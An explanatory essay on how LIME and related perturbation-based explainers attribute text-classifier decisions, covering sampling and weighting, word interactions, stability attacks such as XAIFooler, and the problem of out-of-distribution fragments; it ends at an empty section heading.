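# Why perturbation-based explainers struggle with text classifiers

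## How LIME explains one decision of a text classifier

A perturbation-based explainer explains a machine-learning model's decision by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. People use LIME on tables, images and text, but it has particular trouble with text because of how it processes a sentence.

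### Text classifiers and black boxes

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. It usually computes a probability for each class, and its decision is the class with the highest probability.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or, in most recent neural models, pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use. The simplest way to turn tokens into numbers is the bag of words, a list of how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text. The list doesn't record word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same list.

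A common refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies each word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) uses the factor log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1 for a word that occurs in Nⱼ of N documents. In a collection of 999 documents, a word found in all of them gets the factor 1, and a word found in nine of them gets about 5.6. The resulting list of numbers is then scaled to Euclidean length 1, so deleting a word from a text changes the numbers for all the remaining words.

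Neural classifiers start from embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents one token. Training sets these numbers, and tokens used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The network then combines the embeddings over many layers and can take word order into account.

Even the builders of such a model have difficulty finding the reason for one decision by looking inside it. The tutorial for *TextExplainer*, a tool in the Python model-inspection library ELI5, gives a modest example that sorts newsgroup messages into four topics. It computes TF-IDF values, compresses them to 100 numbers and passes those to a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws curved boundaries between the classes. The pipeline classifies 89% of the test messages correctly, but none of the numbers in its final stage corresponds to an individual word such as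 "kidney".

LIME treats every classifier as a black box, querying it without using its inner workings. The official LIME code needs only a function that takes a list of strings and returns class probabilities. The procedure is the same whether the classifier uses TF-IDF or a large neural network.

### The algorithm step by step

With the default settings of the official code, LIME explains one class probability of one text as follows.

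1. Split the text at spaces and punctuation marks and list its distinct words. Call their number d.
2. Draw a whole number s from 1 to d, with every value equally likely.
3. Choose s of the d words at random and delete every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times and the draw includes it, all ten go. What remains is one sample.
4. Write the sample down a second time as a row of d digits, with 1 for each word still present and 0 for each word gone.
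5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 4,999 samples, and add the untouched text to make 5,000.
6. Query the classifier on all of them and record the probability of the class in question.
7. Give each sample a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
8. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the rows of digits, and report its coefficients.

The 5,000 samples form the neighbourhood, the linear model is the surrogate, and a word's coefficient is its attribution. Because every value of s is equally likely, samples lose about half of their distinct words on average, and many are fragments that nobody would write, which is a separate problem.

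The distance in step 7 is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Between the row of a sample with s words missing and the row of the original, which is all ones, it comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d). The weight π then follows from

π = exp(−distance² / (2ν²)),

where ν, the bandwidth or kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls. The code multiplies all distances by 100 and sets the width to 25, which amounts to ν = 0.25. That gives these weights:

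| Share of distinct words removed | Weight of the sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that a sample's weight depends only on how many words are missing. A sample missing only "the" and one missing only "not" therefore count as equally close to the original, however much each deletion changes the meaning.

The fit in step 8 is a weighted ridge regression. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

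Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ².

yᵢ is the probability that the classifier gave to sample i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is in that sample and 0 otherwise. The first sum measures how far the linear model is from the classifier's outputs, with close samples counting for more. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero with a strength λ that is 1 by default. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty has little effect, and Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis.

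By default, LIME shows the user ten words. To choose them, it fits a model on all the words with a very small penalty, keeps the ten with the largest absolute coefficients, and fits again on those ten. If the user asks for six words or fewer, LIME instead selects words one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the fit.

The write-up that comes with the LIME code shows how to read the result, using a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that separates newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The forest gives one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If both words are deleted, the surrogate predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's probability does fall to about that. Both words come from the message's header and have nothing to do with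 religion, so the explanation exposes a flaw in the classifier.

Some implementations of LIME use different settings. Interpreto, another explanation library, draws 100 samples by default and alters each word with probability 0.5. The official package also has an option to treat each position in the text separately and replace removed words with a placeholder. The LIME documentation recommends this option only for classifiers that use word order, as most now do.

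### Two words that work together

An invented example shows what a linear surrogate can and cannot express. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "not bad" a probability f of 0.7 of being positive. A two-word review has only four possible samples, including the full text and the empty one. The last column shows the predictions of the best linear fit with equal sample weights and no ridge penalty.

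| Sample | f, from the classifier | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.7 | 0.525 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.575 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.325 |

The fit gives "not" a coefficient of +0.25 and "bad" a coefficient of −0.05. It misses every one of the four probabilities by 0.175.

Leave-one-out is a simpler method that scores each word by how much the probability drops when only that word is removed. Removing "not" lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.1, and removing "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so their scores are +0.6 and +0.3. Leave-one-out therefore gives "bad" a positive score, while LIME gives it a negative weight.

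Leave-one-out and the linear fit are both arithmetically correct. The classifier's output is exactly 0.5, minus 0.1 if "not" is present, minus 0.4 if "bad" is present, plus 0.7 if both are. The 0.7 is an interaction, an effect of the pair that neither word has alone. Leave-one-out starts from the full text, where removing either word also removes the interaction. Each word's score therefore includes the full 0.7, which gives −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3 for "bad". The linear fit also uses samples where the other word is already missing. It splits the interaction evenly, which gives −0.1 + 0.35 = 0.25 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05 for "bad".

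Leave-one-out measures a word's effect in the original text, where "bad" raises the score because "not" precedes it. The equal-weight fit instead averages the word's effect over many versions of the text with words removed, and on average "bad" lowers the score a little. A user who sees only a list of words and numbers cannot tell which of these effects the numbers measure.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, gives each word its Shapley value. This is the change in score when the word is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. For "not" the change is −0.1 if it is added first and +0.6 if it is added second, so its value is +0.25. For "bad" the average is −0.05. SHAP and the equal-weight fit always agree when there are two words, but they can differ when there are more.

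### What the theory proves

LIME came without guarantees, and even for a simple classifier it was unclear whether its coefficients meant what people thought they meant. Mardaoui and Garreau answered this question for some cases by analysing the default text version of LIME, leaving out only the step that selects ten words.

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same text give slightly different coefficients. The paper first proves that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, for any classifier with bounded output that reads TF-IDF vectors. LIME draws 5,000 samples, but the proof requires an impossibly large number. That number grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words in the text, and with e^(10/ν²), which alone exceeds 10^69 at the default bandwidth ν. The bound is evidently very pessimistic, because in 100 runs with default settings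 on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the predicted values.

They also gave an exact formula for the fixed values. It implies that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, which helps with models such as random forests that average many simple parts. The formula is easiest to interpret when the bandwidth is very large and all samples weigh about the same. A word's coefficient is then roughly what a user would guess. Up to a constant, it is the average score of the samples that contain the word, minus the typical average for the other words.

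If a classifier only checks whether one given word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also consider a small decision tree that outputs 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" both are. LIME gives those three words clearly positive coefficients and all other words coefficients near zero. The largest is for "food", which the tree checks first. For a long text and equal weights, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two.

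LIME also explains linear classifiers well. Such a classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a learned weight and adds up the products. LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times that word's product, so LIME ranks the words correctly and gives them the right signs. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth and drops small terms, but its result also matched LIME's coefficients well at the default bandwidth on a text with 29 distinct words.

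The same formulas give LIME's coefficients for "not bad" inside a long review whose other words have no effect. With equal weights, each word again gets half of the 0.7 interaction, so the coefficients are again +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". The default weights favour samples that keep most of their words. "Not" and "bad" appear together more often in those samples, so each word's share of the interaction rises to about 63%. The coefficients become roughly +0.34 and +0.04, so the sign for "bad" changes although the classifier is the same. A smaller bandwidth would move both coefficients towards the leave-one-out values of +0.6 and +0.3.

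Mardaoui and Garreau also found in an experiment that the sign of a coefficient can depend on the bandwidth. The coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The ELI5 documentation also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. The choice probably matters little for words with a strong effect of their own. It matters more for negations and fixed phrases, because much of their effect depends on how the words combine.

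The reassuring results are about classifiers simple enough to understand without LIME. For more complicated classifiers, the stability result guarantees that the coefficients settle on stable values, but not that those values describe the classifier well. The proofs also assume TF-IDF vectors, which carry no word order, so they do not apply to the neural models that now do most text classification.

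Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a network with a single layer of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token counts in a transformer's calculation, followed by a linear layer. They derived a formula for LIME's coefficients in terms of the network's parameters. They then compared LIME and gradient-based explanations, which use the rate at which the output changes with the embeddings, with the common practice of reading the attention weights as an explanation.

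The methods gave quite different results, and the paper concludes that LIME and the gradient methods capture more than the attention weights do. In its sentiment analysis example, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive verdict. The attention weights ranked "popular" highest, and because they are never negative, they cannot show the direction of an effect. This is a fair point in LIME's favour, but attention weights are a weak method to compare it with, and the test used a single layer, far fewer than the dozens in a modern language model.

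### How to tell whether an explanation is right

Where no theorem applies, researchers use experiments to test explanations for two properties. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier relies on, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider important. A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should look implausible, as the one with "Host" and "NNTP" does.

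The most common test of faithfulness is deletion, which means removing the words with the highest attributions and measuring how far the probability falls. ELI5 does this with a message about kidney stones that the newsgroup pipeline assigns to medicine with probability 0.995. Removing "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" lowers the probability of medicine to 0.376 and makes Christianity the most likely topic, at 0.414. These words clearly mattered, but the check would be stronger with a control, because removing six other words might also have lowered the probability.

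Two standard scores quantify the deletion test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the top-ranked words, and a large drop supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, and a small drop supports the explanation. For "not bad" with "not" as the single top word, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

The equal-weight fit and leave-one-out both rank "not" first, so both get exactly these scores, even though they disagree about the sign of "bad". Scores of this kind depend only on the ranking of the words. Like LIME, they also rely on deleting words and querying the classifier. If the classifier behaves oddly on texts with missing words, this affects both the explanation and its test.

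Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is meant to avoid that problem. It deletes the top-ranked words from every text in the training and test sets, trains a new classifier on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random deletions. Because the new classifier was trained on texts with missing words, unfamiliarity with such texts can no longer explain a fall in accuracy.

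A drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different classifier from the one whose decision needed explaining. If reviews that contain "awful" usually contain "refund" as well, the new classifier can use "refund" instead without losing accuracy, so a correct explanation fails the test even if the old classifier relied on "awful" alone. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each explanation method needs its own round of training, usually at several levels of deletion.

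LIME also has an internal check that measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on samples. On fresh samples of the kidney-stone message, the surrogate in ELI5 predicted the same class as the pipeline 98.6% of the time, with closer samples counting for more. A poor match can signal that the explanation may be unreliable. The tutorial builds a toy classifier that predicts "medicine" if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The explanation includes "medication" but not the odd length, and the match falls to 79%.

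A good match between the surrogate and the classifier proves less. The tutorial also explains a classifier that reads fragments of four or five characters. Samples that drop whole words cannot show which part of a word mattered, yet the match is still 92%. As the tutorial notes, a score can be high merely because the samples are not varied enough to reveal the surrogate's errors.

The remaining test compares the explainer's top-ranked words with human highlights. Annotators mark the words that justify the correct class, and the researcher measures how much the two sets overlap. This tests plausibility, but it is easy to mistake for a test of faithfulness. The classifier for atheism and Christianity was right on 92.4% of its test messages, partly because the header word "Posting" occurs in about a fifth of all messages and hardly ever in those about Christianity. No annotator would highlight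 "Posting", so an explainer that correctly reported it would score lower on agreement, while one that picked out "God" and "church" regardless of what the classifier does would score well.

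## Why a text has no small changes

LIME's surrogate only has to match the classifier near one input, and "near" is easy to define for numbers. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a stroke from a blood pressure of 140. One can query it again at 141, 140.1 and 140.01. If the model is smooth, the change in risk per unit of pressure approaches a fixed value as the steps shrink. A straight line therefore describes the model well close to 140, however curved it is elsewhere, which justifies a linear surrogate.

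Text consists of discrete symbols, with no values between one and the next. A pixel can be slightly darker and a blood pressure slightly higher, but no word lies slightly beyond "good". Software numbers the words in its vocabulary, but the numbers are only labels, so if "good" is entry 2,204, entry 2,205 might be "Tuesday". There are values between word embeddings, but hardly any correspond to a word.

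The smallest deletion LIME can make is therefore a whole word, with no smaller change to compare it with. A text with ten distinct words has ten versions with one word missing, and 1,023 altered versions in all, including the empty one. LIME draws 4,999 samples, so for a text this short they include most of these versions, although the shortest fragments get very little weight.

LIME makes large changes to images too, because it hides whole patches of pixels. But someone who doubts the result for an image can darken a patch slightly and query the classifier again, which isn't possible with text because a word can't be changed slightly.

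### Three kinds of nearness

A text could be near the sentence "I would not say that the soup here was good" because it has most of the same words, means almost the same thing, or gets almost the same probabilities from the classifier. A text can easily be near the sentence in one of these ways and far from it in another.

Deleting "not" from "I would not say that the soup here was good" reverses its meaning. "Terrible soup in this place" means much the same as the original sentence but shares only the word "soup" with it. A sentiment classifier may give "The lead actor can't sing" exactly the same negative score as the original, although it is about something else. Deleting "Host" and "NNTP" from the newsgroup message about atheism changed the random forest's predicted probability a great deal, even though it changed nothing a reader would care about.

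Closeness in meaning has no agreed scale. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, compare "good" with "bad" and with "frog". On a scale of synonymy from 0 to 1, both score 0. On a scale from −1 to 1, "bad" scores about −1 as an antonym and "frog" scores 0, so "frog" is rated closer to "good" than "bad" is.

LIME can't define a text's neighbourhood by similarity in the classifier's output alone, because samples that barely change the output don't reveal which words affect it. Judging similarity in meaning requires knowledge of the language, which LIME lacks. The remaining option is to count the words each sample shares with the original text.

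### What LIME's distance ignores

LIME's distance depends only on the share of distinct words removed. For the soup sentence, which has ten, it gives these values:

| Sample | Words removed | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would not say that soup here was good | 1 | 0.051 | 0.98 |
| I would say that the soup here was good | 1 | 0.051 | 0.98 |
| not say soup was good | 5 | 0.293 | 0.50 |
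| the soup here was good | 5 | 0.293 | 0.50 |

The third sample is clumsy but still negative, and it gets about half the weight of the second, which means the opposite of the original. Removing a "not" from a longer text lowers the weight even less. In a review with 100 distinct words, removing the one "not" that decides its meaning gives a distance of 0.005 and a weight of 0.9998.

Contracted negations cause a further problem. LIME splits text at punctuation marks by default, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". It then treats that "t" as the same word as the "t" in "don't" and "can't", so a single deletion damages all of these negations.

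LIME spreads an idiom's effect over several words. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to a long review's score only if "over", "the" and "moon" are all present. With equal weights, each of the three words gets a coefficient of 0.3 under Mardaoui and Garreau's formula. In a four-word phrase, each word would get 0.2. A single word with an effect of 0.4 would therefore rank above every word of the idiom, although the idiom has more than twice the effect. The word "the" also gets 0.3 wherever it occurs in the review, because LIME deletes all copies of a word at once.

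The distance doesn't depend on word order. "The soup was good, not bad" and "The soup was bad, not good" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero. LIME only deletes words, so it never turns one sentence into the other, and no coefficient could measure the effect of their order.

A word that occurs in two senses, as in "The waiter was kind, the kind you remember", gets one coefficient for both. How much this matters depends on the texts. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) explained a classifier of cancer pathology reports with a gradient method that scores every occurrence separately. The scores varied with context, but within one report the scores for the same word generally had the same sign, so adding them up lost little. Pathology reports are narrow and technical, and I would expect the signs to agree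 less often in film reviews.

The last difficulty is that LIME removes whole words, while classifiers often use smaller tokens. A neural model may split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". LIME removes all three at once, so it can't show that "un" was decisive. Readers barely notice a typing error such as "terirble" for "terrible", but the classifier may receive several unfamiliar tokens in place of one common one.

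### How far the explanations move

Even without a good measure of how close two texts are, one can require that texts with the same meaning get similar explanations, a property researchers call stability. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested LIME's stability on film reviews (230 tokens long on average), descriptions of symptoms with 21 possible diagnoses (29 tokens) and short texts labelled for gender bias (11 tokens). For each dataset they trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT as classifiers. These are related transformer models that were standard at the time.

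They first left the texts unchanged, varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the usual 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for the symptoms, 82% for the gender-bias texts and 71.5% for the film reviews. Longer texts probably do worse because LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples. Dhaubhadel and colleagues had the same problem with pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. Their explanations changed from run to run with 5,000 samples, and they needed about 50,000 to get repeatable ones, which took minutes per report instead of seconds.

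More samples reduce this kind of instability, so it is mainly a matter of computation. The second experiment changed the texts themselves, using a search program called XAIFooler. The program leaves common function words and the words that LIME ranks highest unchanged. It orders the remaining words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. For each word in that order, it tries replacements with the same part of speech and a similar embedding, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. The predicted class must stay the same, and the number of replacements is limited to a share of the words, which the paper gives as 10% in one place and 20% in another.

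To compare two explanations, XAIFooler uses rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1 − p) Σₘ pᵐ⁻¹ · |Aₘ ∩ Bₘ| / m.

Here Aₘ and Bₘ are the top m words of the two lists, so each term is the share of words they have in common down to rank m. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list.

In one example, a patient describes a skin rash that gets worse in winter and also mentions joint pain. XAIFooler replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The classifier still diagnosed peptic ulcers, an odd match for these symptoms, but "joint" fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

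For BERT, the table gives the average share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top. The rerun column is the baseline because it shows how much LIME varies on an unchanged text.

| Dataset | Top words compared | Rerun, same text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Gender bias | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

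XAIFooler has a clear but moderate effect beyond the baseline, of 11 to 16 percentage points. On the shortest texts, random replacements do nearly as well. RoBERTa and DistilBERT gave similar results.

It is less clear that the replacements preserved meaning. The limit on replacements was never below three words, which is more than a quarter of an eleven-word text. The altered texts were also much less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (here GPT-2), about doubled for the film reviews and the gender-bias texts and quadrupled for the symptoms. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, found cases where replacing one word was enough to change the explanation. In a description of a scaly rash, their new search replaced "covered" with "encompassed", which lowered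 the similarity of the explanations to 48.9%. XAIFooler's search replaced "knees" with "hips", which passed every automatic check although it moved the rash to another part of the body.

Some of the reported instability also comes from how researchers compare explanations. Burger and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same two explanations could be from 10% to 90% similar, depending on the measure. If a search replaces "worried" with "alarmed" and both words rank third, a measure that only matches identical words still counts one word as lost. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) rescored such attacks with partial credit for synonyms. Under the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined, the share of symptom texts with explanations less than 50% similar fell from 98% to 8%. Under RBO with p = 0.5, it stayed at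 24%. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the table above, because XAIFooler never replaces the top-ranked words, so they can drop out only by losing rank.

LIME may not be to blame when its explanation changes. XAIFooler keeps the predicted class fixed, but the classifier may still use the words of the new text differently, and a faithful explanation should then change. Burger, Chen and Le don't settle whether LIME or the classifier is responsible. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey of LIME variants, notes that the person who receives the explanation can't tell which of the two is unstable.

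These XAIFooler-style experiments all used small BERT-type models. The closest later test on larger models is *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared BERT and RoBERTa with four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It mostly used leave-one-out, and it made random edits instead of searching for harmful ones. Replacing words with synonyms changed the top-ranked word in only about 3% of cases for the BERT-type models and 2% for the larger ones.

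Across all types of edit, the top word changed in 47% of cases for the BERT-type models and 12.5% for the larger ones. These averages need some caution because the paper's formula compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word can count as a change even if the same word stays on top. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on only 180 cases, all with BERT, and its top word changed in 74% of them, compared with 59% for leave-one-out.

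The low figure for synonyms is consistent with the XAIFooler results, because a search can find damaging replacements that random choice would rarely pick. Ordinary rewording therefore seems much less of a threat than deliberate manipulation. These studies didn't test whether a search like XAIFooler's would work as well against a large language model.

### Whether counting words is enough

Defenders of LIME can reply that a word-level attribution doesn't need altered samples to stay close in meaning to the original text. It measures how the output depends on which words of this text are present, and the number of missing words is a well-defined distance for that purpose. Treating "not" and "the" alike is even an advantage, because it avoids assuming in advance which words matter. If LIME only used samples that kept the meaning, it would never delete "not", so it could never reveal that a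 classifier ignores negation.

This reply is completely right for some classifiers. Suppose the output is a fixed number plus a separate contribution from each word present. Ignoring the small ridge penalty, the linear fit then recovers those contributions exactly, however the samples are weighted, so LIME's crude distance measure does no harm.

The distance starts to matter when words interact, and the reply is weaker in that case. How LIME divides a joint effect then depends on the number of missing words, so the coefficient of "bad" in "not bad" could change sign with the bandwidth. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) shows LIME giving positive weights to both "not" and "bad" in "This is not bad.", and explains that only the combination made the classifier's prediction positive. That reading is sensible, but users need to know already that the two words belong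 together.

LIME perturbs a review by deleting words, so it can only show how the presence of those words affects the decision. A user may also want to know whether replacing "bad" with "disappointing" would have changed the decision, or whether the explanation would hold for a similar review. LIME can't be used to answer the first question because its samples contain no new words, or the second because it has no measure of similarity between reviews.

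Finally, the reply assumes that the classifier's output on "not say soup was good" shows something about how it handles the full sentence. *LIME-LLM* (2026) disputes this. It blames "broken" texts for unstable and misleading attributions, and proposes using fluent samples written by a language model instead.

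## Meaningless samples and what they do to an explanation

*LIME-LLM* gives "movie bad" as an example of a broken text, which LIME can produce by deleting two words from "The movie was bad". The sample is ungrammatical, but any reader would understand it as negative. How well a classifier classifies it depends on the training data, which may include thousands of similar reviews if it comes from social media.

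Complaints about LIME's samples often mix up four separate faults. A sample can be:

- ungrammatical, because it breaks the rules of the language;
- senseless, because a competent reader can't work out what it means;
- without a class, because none of the classifier's labels fits it;
- out-of-distribution, because it is unlike the classifier's training data.

A meaningless sample makes no sense or has no class. A reader can judge grammar, sense and class from the text alone, but nobody can tell whether a text is out-of-distribution without knowing the training data. Strictly, "out-of-distribution" describes how a text was produced. A person could type "movie bad", but random deletion produces such fragments much more often than people do.

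These faults occur in almost any combination:

| Sample | Classifier | Grammatical | Makes sense | Has a class | Like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie bad | sentiment | no | yes | yes | yes for tweets, less so for edited reviews |
| The train leaves at nine | sentiment, positive or negative only | yes | yes | no | no, if trained on reviews |
| file out play list on youtube | spam | more or less | no | arguably spam | unclear |
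| not the bad soup good was | sentiment, bag of words | no | no | a reader can't tell | yes |
| The cats sleeps | grammaticality | no | yes | yes, "unacceptable" | yes |

The YouTube sample comes from *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* by Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), who applied several explainers to the spam comment "Check out this video on youtube". One of them, Anchors, replaces words with others of the same part of speech, and it produced "file out play list on youtube". The new text keeps the syntax but makes no sense. A moderator would probably still delete it as spam, so a meaningless text can have a class.

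When an explainer perturbs a tweet, any bad grammar in the result may come from the tweet itself. For example, "omg that ending tho" is ungrammatical to begin with, and deleting "that" makes it no worse. Lampridis and colleagues point out that swapping words by part of speech also works badly on tweets because they have little sentence structure to preserve.

A bag-of-words classifier treats "not the bad soup good was" and "The soup was good, not bad" as the same input. Reordering words therefore can't make a text out-of-distribution for it, but deleting them can. "Host" and "NNTP" come from the same header line in the newsgroup messages, so a message with only one of the two is unusual even as a list of word counts.

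### When deletion changes what the classifier judges

A grammaticality classifier's training data contain plenty of ungrammatical sentences, so a fragment is an ordinary member of the class "unacceptable". The classifier is still an awkward case for LIME, because every deletion can alter the property it judges. Deleting "have" from "She have left" repairs the sentence, while deleting "left" leaves it broken, even though the error involves the whole verb, "have left".

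*LIME-LLM* tested this with a BERT classifier on 50 unacceptable sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Annotators marked the words responsible for each error. The score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper's own method, which fills the gaps with fluent text, scored 0.598. That was 135% better than LIME, which implies that LIME scored about 0.25.

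LIME's score of 0.25 is strange because it is much worse than guessing. Reversing LIME's ranking would give about 0.75, which beats the new method. LIME's attributions evidently did contain information about the errors, but with the opposite sign than expected. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that deletion destroys the information on this task, though it suggests the attributions are hard to interpret there. On film reviews, LIME scored about 0.51, which is close to guessing, so reversing the ranking would not help.

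### The argument against unfamiliar samples

The most serious objection to LIME's samples concerns their distance from the training data, not their grammar. It has four steps:

1. LIME's samples are unlike the texts in the training data.
2. Training therefore did not settle the classifier's outputs on them. Those outputs depend partly on incidental things, such as the random numbers from which the network's training started.
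3. LIME fits its surrogate to these outputs.
4. The attributions therefore report accidents as well as what the classifier learned.

The review "not bad" shows how much one such accident can distort an explanation. The classifier gave probabilities of 0.7 to "not bad", 0.1 to "bad", 0.4 to "not" and 0.5 to the empty text. People write "not bad" and "bad" as whole reviews, but hardly anyone submits "not". Suppose a second copy of the classifier, trained with a different random seed, gives "not" a probability of 0.0 and otherwise gives the same outputs as the first.

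In the equal-weight fit, the coefficient of "bad" is the average output with "bad" minus the average output without it. For the first copy, this is −0.05, as before. For the second, it is (0.7 + 0.1)/2 − (0.0 + 0.5)/2 = +0.15. The coefficient of "not" falls from +0.25 to +0.05. "Bad" has changed sign and become the more important word, although the two copies give the same output for every review anyone would write.

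Leave-one-out has the same problem here. It scores "bad" by comparing "not bad" with "not", so its score for "bad" rises from 0.3 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for "not".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an even simpler case. Someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then explains its decisions by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The attribution of "great" is the model's output for "great" minus its output for the mask token. The mask token never occurs in the dictionary, so the sentiment data didn't determine the model's output for it. If "great" gets 0.95, its attribution is 0.45 if the mask token happens to get 0.5, but 0.05 if it gets 0.9.

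The third step holds by construction, but LIME's sample weights reduce its effect. With the default settings and a long text, samples missing more than half of the text's distinct words carry about 18% of the total weight, but those missing more than a quarter carry about half.

The second step is the most doubtful. A neural network applies the same learned weights to every input, so its output doesn't become arbitrary just because a text is unfamiliar. Its output on a fragment may be a sensible extension of what it learned, an accident, or some of both.

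### Confident answers to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked for text fragments on which neural networks behave badly. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word from a text and recalculates the importance of the rest, for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find especially short fragments, they used beam search, which follows several promising orders of removal at once.

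One of the networks answered questions about a paragraph. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question down to "did", the network gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Such cases were common. Feng and colleagues also used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and a set of questions about pictures. The reduced questions and sentences averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. The networks' confidence barely fell for the paragraphs and sentence pairs, and it rose for the questions about pictures.

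People did much worse on the same fragments. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the network had classified correctly and showed them to crowd workers, either in full or reduced. Reducing the text lowered the workers' accuracy from 76% to 41% on the picture task, and from 76% to 28% on sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Accuracy hardly changed on pairs with no clear relation, where workers were right only about half the time even with the full text. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length made by random deletion, workers picked each almost equally often.

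A classifier's confidence therefore can't be used to identify meaningless samples. LIME uses the predicted probabilities without adjusting them, so "did" with 0.91 counts as stronger evidence than a full question with 0.78.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in LIME. Input reduction searches for fragments that keep the prediction, whereas LIME deletes words at random. The experiment also used older network designs than BERT and left part of the input, such as the paragraph or picture, intact in each task. A correct answer to a question reduced to "did" is less surprising when the paragraph contains only a few plausible answers.

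Another result suggests that these outputs aren't accidents. Feng and colleagues fed 50 reduced sentences from each SNLI class into a second network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time. Random starting weights can't explain this agreement. The data is a more likely cause, because SNLI is known to contain clues that let a network guess the relation between two sentences from the second one alone. If "dancing" is such a clue, a high attribution for it would correctly show that the network had learned a bad shortcut.

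Meaningless samples can also expose faults in a classifier. Another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", was about a paragraph that names the practice grounds of two teams. Nobody can answer the question without the word "Broncos", but the network gave the same answer with almost the same confidence when it was removed. Leave-one-out would therefore give "Broncos" a low score. That score is an accurate explanation, despite looking like a poor one, because the network ignored which team the question was about.

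### Whether an accident is still a fact about the model

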